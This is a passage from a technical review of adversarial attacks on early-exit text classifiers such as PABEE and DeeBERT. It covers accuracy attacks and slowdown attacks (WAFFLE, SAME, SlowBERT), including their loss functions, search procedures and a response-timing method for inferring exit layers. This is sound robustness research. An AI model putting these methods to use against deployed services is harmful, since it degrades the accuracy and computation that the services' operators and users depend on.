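PABEE kept the most accuracy under attack on every test set. On the inference tasks it kept more than three times as much as ALBERT, but ALBERT kept very little. About 64% to 81% of attacks on PABEE still succeeded, compared with 88% to 94% of those on ALBERT.

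Zhou and colleagues also say that PABEE raises the number of queries by a large margin. The increase over ALBERT is 29% on SNLI but only 7% to 10% elsewhere, and some of it may be a side effect of the higher survival rate. A failed attack has to try every candidate word, so it usually takes more queries than a successful one. If the averages include failed attacks, a model that survives more often gets a higher average even when successful attacks take the same number of queries. On matched MNLI, for example, 76 queries per success and 110 per failure would reproduce the averages of both ALBERT and PABEE. On SNLI, a failed attack would have to take about three times as many queries as a successful one, which is less plausible, so PABEE may have increased the number of queries a successful attack needs there.

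The comparison between PABEE and Shallow-Deep is cleaner than the one with ALBERT. Zhou and colleagues gave both the same internal classifiers in their main experiments, so if they did the same in the attack tests, only the exit rule differs. PABEE kept 1.6 to 2.1 times as much accuracy under attack as Shallow-Deep. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the attacker having to fool several classifiers at once.

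PABEE and Shallow-Deep probably didn't run at the same speed in the attack test. In the main experiments, their average speed-ups were 1.57 and 1.95, or about 7.6 and 6.2 layers out of 12. Zhou and colleagues don't state the patience, the confidence threshold or the speed for the attack test, so some of PABEE's advantage over Shallow-Deep could come from running more layers before exiting. They also give a single figure for each model and test set, with no spread across training runs. That matters little for PABEE's lead of 11 to 20 points over ALBERT, but more for Shallow-Deep's lead of 4 to 6.

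### DeeBERT ahead of PABEE

Coalson and colleagues ran plain TextFooler and A2T on three early-exit models as a baseline for their own slowdown attack. Each model used the backbone from its original paper, which was BERT for DeeBERT and ALBERT for PABEE and PastFuture. In each cell below, the number before the arrow is the accuracy on unaltered text, and the numbers after it are the accuracy under TextFooler and then under A2T.

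| Task | DeeBERT (BERT) | PABEE (ALBERT) | PastFuture (ALBERT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 63 → 48 / 52 | 79 → 34 / 57 | 74 → 41 / 58 |
| MRPC | 82 → 75 / 75 | 87 → 37 / 63 | 88 → 36 / 58 |
| QNLI | 88 → 78 / 81 | 91 → 33 / 71 | 92 → 52 / 74 |
| QQP | 92 → 67 / 74 | 92 → 31 / 61 | 92 → 50 / 64 |
| CoLA | 79 → 57 / 66 | 82 → 5 / 38 | – |
| MNLI | – | 83 → 25 / 52 | 86 → 42 / 59 |
| SST-2 | – | 93 → 22 / 76 | – |

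The two studies agree fairly well about PABEE. On MNLI, the only task they share, attacks cut PABEE's accuracy from 83% to 25% here and from 85% to 30% in the 2020 test.

DeeBERT's results are surprising. On QNLI, TextFooler fooled it on only 11% of the inputs it had classified correctly, compared with 64% for PABEE. Full-depth BERT usually does much worse than DeeBERT. *Beyond Preserved Accuracy* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) measured after-attack accuracies for full-depth BERT of 8.1% on MNLI and 7.5% on SST-2. DeeBERT has no results on those two tasks, so a direct comparison isn't possible, but no full-depth BERT result of this kind comes close to DeeBERT's 78%.

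PastFuture also stops at an entropy threshold, but it has the same ALBERT backbone as PABEE. Under TextFooler, it kept 7 to 19 points more accuracy than PABEE on four of the five tasks they share, and one point less on MRPC. Its speed-up was 2, while PABEE at patience 6 can't exceed 1.71. In the 2020 test, however, a confidence threshold on ALBERT did worse than patience.

### Speed, tasks and labels

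PABEE lost more accuracy than DeeBERT on all five tasks that the models share, so the choice of tasks can't explain DeeBERT's lead. Speed can't explain it either, because the two models skipped similar amounts of computation on unaltered text.

But a model that favours one answer can score well on some of these tasks even under attack. About two thirds of the sentence pairs in MRPC are paraphrases, so a model that always predicted "paraphrase" would score about 68% no matter what the attacker did. DeeBERT's 75% is not far above that. On RTE, where the two labels are about equally common, DeeBERT started at 63%, only about 13 points above guessing. QNLI and QQP are better evidence, because DeeBERT was accurate on both and each has plenty of data.

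On CoLA, a word substitution can change the correct label by making an acceptable sentence unacceptable. For example, Coalson and colleagues' own attack, which picks synonyms the way TextFooler does, changed "I'll work on it if I can" to "I'll task on it if me can". A model that rejects the new sentence is right, but its answer counts as an error. PABEE's fall from 82% to 5% on this task may therefore reflect sensitivity to bad grammar as much as vulnerability to attack.

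Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, asked people to judge individual word substitutions from four attacks on BERT. They combined these judgements with a probability analysis and concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning. This problem affects every figure in this kind of research to some degree. After-attack accuracy can still rank models that all face the same attack, but much of what it measures is how they respond to sentences that are odd or have changed in meaning.

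### Testing the backbone

The difference in backbone is the most obvious possible explanation. Coalson and colleagues also trained PABEE on BERT, but they attacked that version only with WAFFLE, which is designed to make every exit undecided and lowers accuracy as a by-product. The table shows how many points of accuracy PABEE lost on each backbone.

| Task | PABEE on ALBERT | PABEE on BERT |
|---|---|---|
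| RTE | 22 | 17 |
| MNLI | 55 | 52 |
| MRPC | 39 | 27 |
| QQP | 20 | 22 |
| SST-2 | 36 | 36 |

BERT did better on the two small tasks, RTE and MRPC, and about the same on the large ones. If the backbone matters as little under plain TextFooler, it can't explain the 48-point gap on QNLI, where PABEE lost 58 points and DeeBERT lost 10.

When both exit rules run on BERT, the gap is much smaller. Under WAFFLE, DeeBERT lost only 5 to 7 points less than PABEE: 12 against 17 on RTE, 21 against 27 on MRPC, 26 against 32 on QNLI and 15 against 22 on QQP. Chen and colleagues also tested both on BERT, using the word-level version of their slowdown attack, SAME. The losses were almost equal on SST-2, where DeeBERT fell from 89.9% to 63.5% and PABEE from 90.8% to 64.2%. On mismatched MNLI, DeeBERT lost more, 32 points against 24.

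TextFooler produces the large gap, and A2T produces a much smaller one on some tasks. The large gap does not appear under attacks that use the predictions of all the exits, which suggests that it comes from how the standard attacks search.

### What an exiting model tells the attacker

TextFooler scores each replacement by the probability the model gives the correct label. This works well when that probability changes smoothly, but the changes are often not smooth when an entropy threshold determines where the model exits.

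Suppose a two-class DeeBERT has a threshold of 0.3, so it can exit early only if one class has a probability above about 0.91. A review exits at layer 4 with a probability of 0.92 for the correct label. The attacker tries a word substitution that lowers the probability at layer 4 to 0.85. This is too low to exit, so the model continues to layer 5, where the probability is 0.95. The attacker sees only the rise from 0.92 to 0.95, so the search rejects the substitution even though it made layer 4 less confident in the correct label.

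The threshold also keeps the correct label's probability either above 0.91 or below 0.09 unless the input reaches the last layer. The attacker therefore gets little warning before the probability jumps from one range to the other.

Work on ordinary classifiers shows that the probabilities available to an attack can greatly affect how robust a model appears. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) found that models with extremely high or low confidence appear significantly more robust, because their narrow range of probabilities gives the attack's search no direction. The paper calls this an illusion of robustness. In *Accuracy of TextFooler black box adversarial attacks on 01 loss sign activation* (2024), the models computed their probabilities by counting the votes in an ensemble. Under attack, the most robust version's accuracy on IMDB film reviews fell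 from 80.7% to 67.9%, while that of ordinary convolutional networks fell from 86.9% to 0.3%. The paper says the vote counts gave TextFooler too little information to attack effectively.

DeeBERT shows signs of the same effect. WAFFLE doesn't aim for wrong answers, so it should reduce accuracy less than TextFooler does. The TextFooler-based version of WAFFLE did reduce accuracy less for PABEE on all seven tasks and for PastFuture on all five. But it lowered DeeBERT's accuracy to 61% on MRPC and 62% on QNLI, compared with 75% and 78% under plain TextFooler. TextFooler evidently missed many altered texts that DeeBERT misclassifies. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because WAFFLE returns its altered text even when it misses its target, and it may change more words. Still, DeeBERT's 78% on QNLI seems to reflect the limits of TextFooler more than the robustness of the model.

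Another way to avoid misleading probabilities is to generate the altered texts by attacking one model and then test them on another, so that the search doesn't use the target's outputs. Coalson and colleagues did this with WAFFLE for models that all used BERT. The table shows how many points of accuracy the target lost.

| Source of the altered texts | DeeBERT, RTE | PABEE, RTE | DeeBERT, QQP | PABEE, QQP |
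|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second model with the same exit rule | 12 | 4 | 14 | 20 |
| PABEE for DeeBERT, and DeeBERT for PABEE | 14 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| PastFuture | 13 | 8 | 21 | 15 |
| Average | 13 | 8 | 18 | 20 |

Neither exit rule is clearly better here. DeeBERT lost more on RTE, and PABEE lost slightly more on QQP. On QQP, DeeBERT also lost more on texts written for PABEE and PastFuture than on texts written for DeeBERT itself, where it lost 15 points. This is consistent with DeeBERT's outputs misdirecting the search, but the comparison is indirect because WAFFLE has a different goal.

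The 2020 results are the main difficulty for this explanation. Shallow-Deep also exits only when it is confident, and on a two-class task such as Yelp its rule is nearly the same as DeeBERT's. It should therefore have misled TextFooler in the same way, but its accuracy under attack was only 11.4%. The threshold might have been set differently, or DeeBERT's training might matter. DeeBERT's internal classifiers sit on frozen layers and are often confident for bad reasons. Their probabilities could therefore be less useful to an attacker than those of a jointly trained ALBERT, but nobody has tested this.

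An edit can also change which classifier makes the prediction in PABEE, even though PABEE exits on agreement rather than confidence. An edit that interrupts a run of agreement sends the input to a later layer, whose probabilities may be quite different. Some of PABEE's advantage over full-depth ALBERT could therefore also come from these changes misleading the attack's search, rather than from the difficulty of fooling several classifiers.

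### The missing full-depth control

PABEE can stop early, and joint training has also given it different weights from the ALBERT it was compared with. That training might make the backbone more robust even if the model never used its exits. If it instead makes the backbone less robust, the exits improve robustness more than the 2020 table shows.

Attacking the trained PABEE model again, with all twelve layers run on every input, would show whether its gain over ALBERT comes from training or from the exits. On matched MNLI, ALBERT kept 9.8% and PABEE 30.2%. If PABEE's final classifier kept about 30%, training would explain the gain. If it kept about 10%, the exits would have to explain it, either by making the model harder to fool or by misleading the attack's search.

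The Shallow-Deep result doesn't settle this. It kept 15.4% with probably the same weights as PABEE, which might suggest that training adds at most a few points. But its confidence rule could also have removed robustness that the full-depth model had.

No published study appears to report this comparison for early-exit text classifiers under word substitution. Zhou and colleagues attacked the original ALBERT instead, and their theorem on accuracy assumes that the original classifier and PABEE's final classifier have the same error rate. Coalson and colleagues compared early-exit models with each other. The nearest match, from a different field, is Najmuldeen and Mousavi's *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026). They attacked frozen text-generating models at several fixed exits and at full depth, and found the shallowest exits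 more robust.

No one appears to have published after-attack accuracies for an ordinarily trained PABEE at several patience values either. If the ensemble argument is right, a run of seven classifiers should be harder to fool than a run of three, and these accuracies would help test that. Chen and colleagues ran TextFooler, A2T and three other standard attacks on models at two exit settings but reported only the effect on speed.

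Coalson and colleagues give results at patience 6 and patience 2 for models trained on attacked texts. For the models trained with A2T, the accuracy under TextFooler was as follows:

| Task | Patience | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Efficacy before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 6 | 81 | 8 | 0.04 |
| RTE | 2 | 72 | 24 | 0.13 |
| SST-2 | 6 | 92 | 5 | 0.04 |
| SST-2 | 2 | 89 | 10 | 0.08 |

The models were more robust at the lower patience on both tasks, contrary to the ensemble argument. At patience 6, the models trained on attacked texts had an efficacy of 0.04, so they exited early rarely, if at all, and were close to multi-exit models run to full depth. Their after-attack accuracy was 5% on SST-2 and 8% on RTE, compared with 22% and 34% for the ordinarily trained PABEE, which did exit early. This fits the idea that exiting early raises after-attack accuracy. But training on attacked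 texts also changed the weights, so these models can't serve as the missing control for the effect of early exits.

That control would take little work, because Coalson and colleagues have released their trained models and attack code. In a 12-layer PABEE model the counter can't reach 11 before the last layer, so setting the patience to 11 or more turns early exit off without retraining. It would also be useful to run all twelve layers and return the majority vote. If this did as well as PABEE, the benefit would come from combining several classifiers, and stopping early would add only speed.

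### Models that are smaller for every input

Compressed models can show the effect of depth without an exit rule. If a 6-layer model were much more robust than a 12-layer one, PABEE's results might come only from running fewer layers. Xu and colleagues, the same six researchers who developed PABEE, tested this with TextFooler. They fine-tuned a 12-layer BERT on MNLI and compared it with versions compressed in different ways, running each three times. The accuracies before the attack are for matched MNLI.

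| Model | Layers | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12 | 84.5 | 8.1 | 89.6 |
| First six layers, fine-tuned again | 6 | 81.1 | 4.4 | 78.0 |
| Six layers trained to match BERT's probabilities | 6 | 81.1 | 6.2 | 80.1 |
| DistilBERT | 6 | 82.4 | 5.9 | 80.8 |
| TinyBERT | 6 | 82.7 | 6.7 | 82.1 |
| BERT-PKD | 6 | 81.3 | 6.4 | 81.9 |
| BERT-of-Theseus | 6 | 81.8 | 8.3 | 89.7 |
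| 45% of attention heads removed | 12 | 80.9 | 9.1 | 90.5 |
| 8-bit weights, rounded after training | 12 | 80.7 | 40.2 | 91.6 |
| 8-bit weights, rounded during training | 12 | 83.4 | 6.8 | 82.7 |

DistilBERT, TinyBERT and BERT-PKD are trained to imitate a larger model, a method called knowledge distillation. BERT-of-Theseus instead gradually replaces parts of the large model with smaller ones during training.

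Halving the depth did not make BERT more robust. The simplest version, which keeps only the first six layers, lost almost half of the full model's already low accuracy under attack and took fewer queries to attack. Better training recovered some or all of the loss, and BERT-of-Theseus matched the full model. Depth mattered even less on SST-2, where a 6-layer distilled model had 7.2% accuracy under attack and the 12-layer one had 7.5%.

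This makes it unlikely that PABEE was more robust than ALBERT just because it ran fewer layers. PABEE runs more than six layers on average, and in these tests depth has only a small effect, with shallower models mostly less robust. The difference could still come from PABEE's training, its exit rule or a misled attack search.

The quantised model's results are a reason to interpret large gains cautiously. Quantisation stores the weights with less precision, in this case by rounding them to 8 bits after training. This kept all twelve layers and lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.8 points, but it raised after-attack accuracy to 40.2%, five times the original and a larger gain than PABEE's on the same task. A round of fine-tuning afterwards brought after-attack accuracy back down to 7.1%.

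Xu and colleagues suggest that the rounding works as regularisation, meaning it undoes some overfitting. *The Impact of Quantization on the Robustness of Transformer-based Text Classifiers* (2024) also found large gains in robustness for BERT and DistilBERT under TextFooler and two other attacks. It argues that lower precision makes a model less sensitive to changes in its input.

Less informative probabilities could be another reason, since TextFooler depends on them. Xu and colleagues measured how closely each compressed model matched the original BERT. The rounded model agreed with BERT's labels about as often as any other compressed model, at 89.6%, but its probabilities were the furthest from BERT's, scoring 80.8 out of 100. However, a model that had also been pruned and distilled scored 86.3 for its probabilities and still kept 38.4% accuracy after rounding, so distance from BERT's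 probabilities can't be the whole reason.

### Size does not predict robustness

In *Compressed models are NOT miniature versions of large models*, Rai, Pal and Awekar (2024) compared six sizes of BERT on 1,000 film reviews from the IMDB test set. They used BERT-ATTACK, which finds the words that most influence the prediction and uses a BERT model to suggest replacements that fit the context.

| Model | Layers | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
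|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 24 | 340 | 94.4 | 56.4 |
| BERT-base | 12 | 110 | 91.3 | 22.0 |
| BERT-medium | 8 | 41.7 | 90.7 | 31.4 |
| DistilBERT | 6 | 66 | 92.2 | 34.4 |
| BERT-mini | 4 | 11.3 | 88.9 | 24.6 |
| Tiny BERT | 2 | 4.4 | 85.1 | 11.0 |

Rai and colleagues conclude that compressed models are more vulnerable than the large model they replace. All five compressed models were more vulnerable than BERT-large, but the ones with 8, 6 and 4 layers were more robust than BERT-base.

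BERT-base may have been at a disadvantage because the same pretrained network also supplied the replacement words, which might suit its weaknesses especially well. Without BERT-base, the ranking follows the number of parameters exactly, but it doesn't follow depth, since the 6-layer DistilBERT ranks above the 8-layer BERT-medium. The shallower models in this set also tend to have shorter vectors (128 numbers in Tiny BERT and 1,024 in BERT-large), so the experiment can't separate the effect of depth from that of overall size.

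Whether DistilBERT is more robust than BERT-base also depends on the attack and the task. It was more robust here, but 5.9% to 8.1% less robust in the MNLI test with TextFooler.

Robustness can change a great deal even when depth stays the same. In *Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models*, Zheng, Bao and colleagues (2022) removed individual weights from a 12-layer BERT and then fine-tuned the rest. On IMDB, full BERT had 12.2% accuracy under TextFooler. With 20% of the weights removed, accuracy was 7.2% when they discarded the smallest weights, the usual method, and 55.6% when they used an adversarial loss to choose which weights to keep. On the news topics of AG News, full BERT had 14.9% accuracy under attack. With 40% of the weights removed, accuracy was 11.0% with the usual method and 28.5% with the adversarial loss.

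All three versions had about 94% accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews, so the difference in robustness could not be seen from accuracy alone. The robust versions benefit from selection, because Zheng and colleagues tried several amounts of pruning and reported the most robust one. But the 43-point gain from changing which weights remain is far larger than any effect of halving the depth on MNLI or SST-2.

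### Why compression is an imperfect stand-in

A compressed 6-layer model runs all six layers on every input, whereas an early-exit model runs fewer layers on easy inputs than on hard ones. An attacker's edit can turn an easy input into a hard one, so PABEE may run layers that it skipped on the original text. Those layers could either correct an error or introduce one. The compressed model has no extra layers that might correct an error, but an edit also cannot shift its prediction to a weaker classifier.

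The layers are also trained differently. Fine-tuning a 6-layer model adapts all six layers to a single classifier at the top. In an early-exit model, fine-tuning either adapts the first six layers to many classifiers at once, as in PABEE, or doesn't adapt them to the early classifiers at all, as in DeeBERT. The sixth classifier of an early-exit model may therefore be weaker than a separate 6-layer model, so results for compressed models could make early exits look more robust than they are.

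A compressed model also answers every query from the same classifier, so TextFooler can compare its probabilities from one query to the next without a change of exit affecting the comparison. Compressed models are therefore good for studying depth, but they can't be used to measure how much of an early-exit model's apparent robustness comes from exit changes misleading the attack's search.

Most of the evidence on compression concerns BERT, whose layers each have their own weights, while PABEE's strongest results are for ALBERT, whose layers share one set. Cutting ALBERT from twelve layers to six removes repeated uses of the same layer rather than separately trained layers, so it may affect robustness differently than cutting BERT does. Zhou and colleagues trained 6-layer and 9-layer versions of ALBERT for their speed comparison. These would have been close to PABEE's 7.6 layers, but the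 attack test didn't include them.

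## Attacks that take away the speed

At worst, a slowdown attack makes the model run every layer once, so the model never becomes much slower than a full-depth model. Under attack, a model with a speed-up of 1.5 can take about 50% longer, and a model with a speed-up of 2 about twice as long. How close an attacker can get to this limit depends on the exit rule, the backbone and the attacker's access to the model.

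### The original attack on image models

Hong and colleagues first checked whether existing attacks on accuracy already slowed multi-exit image networks. Mostly they didn't, and some sped the networks up. One attack that tries to fool all the exits on average cut a MobileNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87% to 3% but raised the network's efficacy from 0.83 to 0.93. The exits gave wrong answers with high confidence, and the network stops computing at the first confident exit.

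Their own attack, DeepSloth, therefore tries to make the exits uncertain rather than wrong. With m classes, it pushes every exit towards giving each class a probability of 1/m. This uniform distribution fails both a confidence test and an entropy test. DeepSloth adds up the cross-entropy between each exit's prediction and the uniform distribution, then uses the gradient of this sum to change the pixels slightly. On CIFAR-10, it reduced a VGG-16's efficacy from 0.77 to 0.01 and its accuracy from 88% to 13%.

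An attacker can slow the network without greatly reducing its accuracy. When Hong and colleagues shifted the target slightly towards the correct class, the same network kept 81% accuracy at an efficacy of 0.02, so nearly all of the saving disappeared. Anyone monitoring only the answers would have seen just a modest drop in accuracy.

The method is hard to carry over to text for two reasons. An attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, so they have to search by replacing whole words. PABEE's patience rule also ignores confidence, so PABEE exits at the earliest possible layer even if every classifier gives "negative" a probability of only 51%.

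### What one label change costs

To slow PABEE down, an attacker has to make the predicted label change between layers. Suppose a 12-layer model has a patience of 6, and its classifiers all agree through layer k, but the label changes at layer k + 1. The counter restarts there, so the model exits at layer k + 7 if the label doesn't change again.

| Label change | Exit layer | Extra layers |
|---|---|---|
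| none | 7 | 0 |
| after layer 1 | 8 | 1 |
| after layer 2 | 9 | 2 |
| after layer 3 | 10 | 3 |
| after layer 4 | 11 | 4 |
| after layer 5 | 12 | 5 |
| after layer 6 | 12 (counter only reaches 5) | 5 |

A single change after layer 5 or 6 therefore forces all twelve layers to run, but a change after layer 7 has no effect because the model has already stopped.

Lower patience makes this harder. To keep a 12-layer model running to the end, the attacker has to split the first 11 classifiers into runs of at most t that predict the same label, where t is the patience. This takes at least ⌈11/t⌉ − 1 label changes: one at a patience of 6 or 7, two at 4 or 5, three at 3, and five at 2. Zhou and colleagues got their best accuracy at a patience of 6 or 7, where one well-placed change removes the whole speedup.

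With an entropy threshold, the attacker has to influence more classifiers but doesn't have to change each one's output as much. With two classes and a threshold of 0.3, the attacker has to keep the probability of either class below about 0.91 at all eleven internal classifiers, but doesn't have to change any classifier's label or bring its probabilities close to 50/50.

### WAFFLE

Coalson and colleagues brought the uniform target to text. WAFFLE gives each candidate text a score for how undecided the exits are. For N classes, with Fᵢ for the probabilities at exit i and u for the uniform distribution, the score is:

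s = Σ (1 − |Fᵢ − u| / (N − 1))

Here |Fᵢ − u| is the sum of the absolute differences over the classes. Coalson and colleagues say the score ranges from 0 to 1, so they presumably average over the exits rather than sum. On a two-class task, a 95/5 prediction contributes 0.1 and a 60/40 prediction contributes 0.8. On a three-class task such as MNLI, even a completely certain prediction contributes 1/3.

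The score has to be bounded because the search stops at a preset value. DeepSloth's cross-entropy has no upper limit, and Coalson and colleagues say that using it directly would produce texts completely different from the originals.

The search follows TextFooler, except that it ranks words and their replacements by how much they raise this score. Coalson and colleagues present this version as a black-box attack, but the score uses the probabilities from every exit. An ordinary service would return only the probabilities from the exit where the model stops, so the attacker needs access to the model's internals, though not to its gradients.

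These are the efficacies before and after the TextFooler version of WAFFLE:

| Task | DeeBERT (BERT) | PABEE (ALBERT) | PastFuture (ALBERT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 0.34 → 0.11 | 0.24 → 0.09 | 0.51 → 0.17 |
| MRPC | 0.35 → 0.09 | 0.32 → 0.08 | 0.50 → 0.15 |
| QNLI | 0.35 → 0.10 | 0.31 → 0.06 | 0.50 → 0.07 |
| QQP | 0.36 → 0.22 | 0.37 → 0.17 | 0.52 → 0.25 |
| CoLA | 0.34 → 0.13 | 0.32 → 0.08 | – |
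| MNLI | – | 0.28 → 0.05 | 0.50 → 0.05 |
| SST-2 | – | 0.37 → 0.08 | – |

An efficacy of about 0.04 means no early exits, so the models with the lowest values here have lost almost all of their speedup. The average number of layers used is roughly 12.5 − 12 × efficacy. By this formula, PABEE went from about 8.1 layers to 11.5 on SST-2, and PastFuture from 6.5 to 11.9 on MNLI.

All three exit rules lost the least speedup on QQP. The amount of training data can't explain this, because MNLI also has a lot, and PABEE and PastFuture lost nearly all of their speedup there.

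The A2T version of WAFFLE, which considers only 20 synonyms per word, was much weaker. It left PABEE with an efficacy of 0.29 on SST-2 and PastFuture with 0.26 on MNLI.

Coalson and colleagues also timed DeeBERT on a graphics processor. Across five tasks, the altered texts took 21% to 38% longer than the originals. On MRPC, the time rose from 7.8 to 10.7 seconds. The slowdown is real, but the running time of a model set to a speed-up of about 1.5 could rise by only about 50%.

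### SAME

SAME, from Chen and colleagues, directly targets both kinds of exit rule. Its first loss again uses the uniform target, and its second is meant to make successive classifiers disagree.

For the second loss, SAME assigns each classifier a target label. If the classifier's current label differs from the previous classifier's target, SAME uses the current label as the target. Otherwise, it uses the classifier's second most likely label. On a two-class task, the targets therefore alternate. If the first classifier originally predicts "negative", the targets are "positive", "negative", "positive" and so on to the last layer. If every classifier predicted its target, PABEE's counter would stay at 0 throughout, but one or two changes are often enough.

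SAME also weights the layers by where the model currently exits:

- wᵢ = α for layers before the exit
- wᵢ = β^(i − exit) for the exit layer and later ones

The attack is meant to concentrate on layers that the model hasn't reached yet. If an input exits at layer 8 and β is 2, layers 8 to 12 get weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Putting the largest weight on layer 12 seems wasteful, because there is no computation left to save by the time the last classifier makes its prediction.

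The disagreement loss causes most of the slowdown in models that use patience to decide when to exit. On SST-2, it cut the speed-up of PABEE on BERT from 1.98 to 1.15 by itself, and the complete method cut it to 1.08. On QNLI, the speed-up fell from 1.58 to 1.11 with the disagreement loss alone and to 1.10 with the complete method.

In each round, SAME uses gradients to find the words that most affect the loss, generates 100 candidate edits and keeps the five that delay the exit longest. One version replaces whole words, and the other swaps, inserts or deletes letters or substitutes lookalike characters. Both may change at most 10% of the words, or two words in a 20-word review.

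Chen and colleagues chose exit settings at which the model lost at most 2% or 4% of its accuracy. The SAME attack removed an average of about 80% of the gain in speed, defined as the speed-up minus 1. On SST-2, DeeBERT's speed-up fell from 2.40 to 1.10, a loss of 93% of the gain. The share of inputs that needed at least 11 of the 12 layers rose from 3% to 77%. The number of layers DeeBERT skipped per input fell from 7.0 to 1.1, a slightly smaller loss of 84%.

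Even when limited to changing 3% of the words, the word version of the attack removed 70% of the gain for both DeeBERT and PABEE on BERT, at the stricter accuracy setting. Since 3% of a 20-word sentence is less than one word, the limit must in practice allow one change in many shorter texts. Deeper models were nearly as vulnerable, with 24-layer versions of BERT losing 89% of the gain on SST-2 and MNLI, compared with 93% for 12-layer versions.

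The word version of SAME can replace words with non-synonyms. It picks the replacement expected to increase the loss most and relies on the word limit to preserve the meaning. On SST-2, the altered sentences had an average cosine similarity to the originals of 0.89 for the word version and 0.96 for the character version. Replacing one word can reverse a review's meaning while leaving most of the sentence intact, so an average of 0.89 is weak evidence that the label is still correct. This matters less for a slowdown attack than for an attack on accuracy, because the extra layers run whatever the text means.

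RoBERTa lost a smaller share of its speed gain to SAME than BERT did. The table shows the share lost to plain TextFooler and to the word version of SAME, with gains summed over Chen and colleagues' eight test sets at the 2% setting.

| Exit rule and backbone | Lost to TextFooler | Lost to SAME |
|---|---|---|
| DeeBERT on BERT | 29% | 90% |
| DeeBERT on RoBERTa | 14% | 57% |
| PABEE on BERT | 43% | 86% |
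| PABEE on ALBERT | 40% | 84% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to RoBERTa's longer pretraining on more text. This explanation is plausible, but they tested RoBERTa only with the entropy rule, and RoBERTa offered no protection on CoLA, where the speed-up fell from 1.29 to 1.01.

### Finding the exit layer with a clock

WAFFLE and SAME both use predictions that a service normally keeps to itself. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *SlowBERT*, describe an attack that needs only the returned probabilities and the response time. Its score is:

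H = 100 · P − C

P is the exit layer, and C is the cross-entropy between the returned probabilities and the uniform distribution. The attack ranks an edit that delays the exit by a layer above any edit that doesn't. Among edits with the same exit layer, it selects the one that brings the returned probabilities closest to uniform.

The attacker can estimate P without seeing inside the model, because each additional layer takes time. Zhang and colleagues sent many texts to a 12-layer model and grouped the response times into clusters. The best fit was 12 clusters, which revealed the number of exits. They could then identify nearly all of the early exits and more than 85% of the late ones.

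On SST-2 with an ALBERT backbone, the average number of layers changed as follows:

| Exit rule | Original text | Attack with known exits | Attack with timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence above 0.85 | 1.5 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Confidence above 0.95 | 2.3 | 10.2 | 10.1 |
| Patience 3 | 4.3 | 9.2 | 8.5 |
| Patience 5 | 6.4 | 10.9 | 10.5 |
| Patience 7 | 8.3 | 11.5 | 11.3 |

Attacks based on timing worked almost as well as attacks based on knowing the exits. But Zhang and colleagues ran the models on their own hardware, and delays from a network and a busy server would make the measurements noisier.

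The results for patience match the count of label changes above. At patience 3, 5 and 7, forcing all twelve layers to run takes three, two and one label changes, and the attack with known exits removed 64%, 81% and 88% of the saved layers. A stricter confidence threshold also lost a larger share of its saved layers. A more cautious exit rule therefore saves fewer layers, but an attacker can more easily remove nearly all of that saving.

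SlowBERT's edits are rougher than WAFFLE's. Besides replacing words, it misspells them and splits them with spaces, and on SST-2 the average similarity between the altered and original texts was only 0.63 to 0.76.

Zhang and colleagues also ran their search with DeepSloth's uniform target, which barely affected patience on MRPC. At patience 5 on ALBERT, the average exit moved from layer 7.1 to 7.3, compared with 11.2 for SlowBERT. WAFFLE also has a uniform target, but it took PABEE from about 8.7 layers to 11.5 on the same task, even though PABEE ignores confidence. Differences between the searches could explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues edited only the first sentence of each pair and tried few replacements per word, whereas WAFFLE can edit both sentences and choose from many synonyms. Their model also needed two label changes, while Coalson and colleagues' model needed one. A uniform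 target can slow PABEE only indirectly, because classifiers close to 50/50 change their labels easily.

### Why attacks on accuracy cause less delay

Coalson et al. and Chen et al. both report that ordinary attacks don't slow the models much. This is true of DeeBERT in the WAFFLE tests, where TextFooler changed its efficacy by no more than 0.04 on four of the five tasks, including QQP, where it rose from 0.36 to 0.40.

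An attack can make an early-exit model faster because of the exit rule. Under an entropy threshold, the model stops early only when an exit gives a confident prediction, so when TextFooler fools DeeBERT before the last layer, it has found a text that makes an exit confidently wrong. In Chen and colleagues' results, HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose replacements, caused the largest increase in speed. It raised the speed-up of DeeBERT on RoBERTa from 2.09 to 6.48 on QQP, so the average input exited before completing the second layer.

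Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a review that says a film seems naked at first, "but it goes deeper than that". An attack on accuracy misspells "deeper" and leaves "but" intact, so the model can still use "but" to give more weight to the second half of the sentence and stop early. SAME misspells "but" as "bujt". A human can still follow the sentence, but the early classifiers no longer have a clear sign of which half matters, so the model keeps running.

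Ordinary attacks can cause more than a little delay under other exit rules. In Chen and colleagues' tests, plain TextFooler removed about 40% of PABEE's speed gain. In Coalson and colleagues' tests, it lowered PastFuture's efficacy on QNLI from 0.50 to 0.19. Coalson and colleagues attribute this drop to PastFuture's sensitivity to input changes rather than to TextFooler being good at causing delay, but the model's owner has to run the extra layers in either case.

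PABEE loses speed when an edit fools the later classifiers but not the earlier ones. The predicted label then changes partway through the network and the counter restarts, so the delay is a by-product of the errors. DeeBERT's entropy threshold does not depend on earlier labels, so the same edit does not slow it down if the later classifiers are confident.

### Are complex exit rules more vulnerable?

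Coalson and colleagues conclude that more complex exit rules are more vulnerable to slowdown. PastFuture is the most vulnerable in their ranking, followed by PABEE and then DeeBERT. Chen and colleagues find exit rules based on entropy and patience about equally vulnerable.

WAFFLE's results only partly support the ranking. On the four tasks that all three models share, the average loss of efficacy was 0.22 for DeeBERT, 0.21 for PABEE and 0.35 for PastFuture. PABEE therefore did no worse than DeeBERT, while PastFuture lost the most. But Coalson and colleagues had set PastFuture to run at twice the full-depth speed, so it had the most efficacy to lose. If an efficacy of 0.04 is counted as zero, DeeBERT lost an average of 71% of what it could lose, PABEE 78% and PastFuture 75%. The backbones also differ, since only DeeBERT used BERT.

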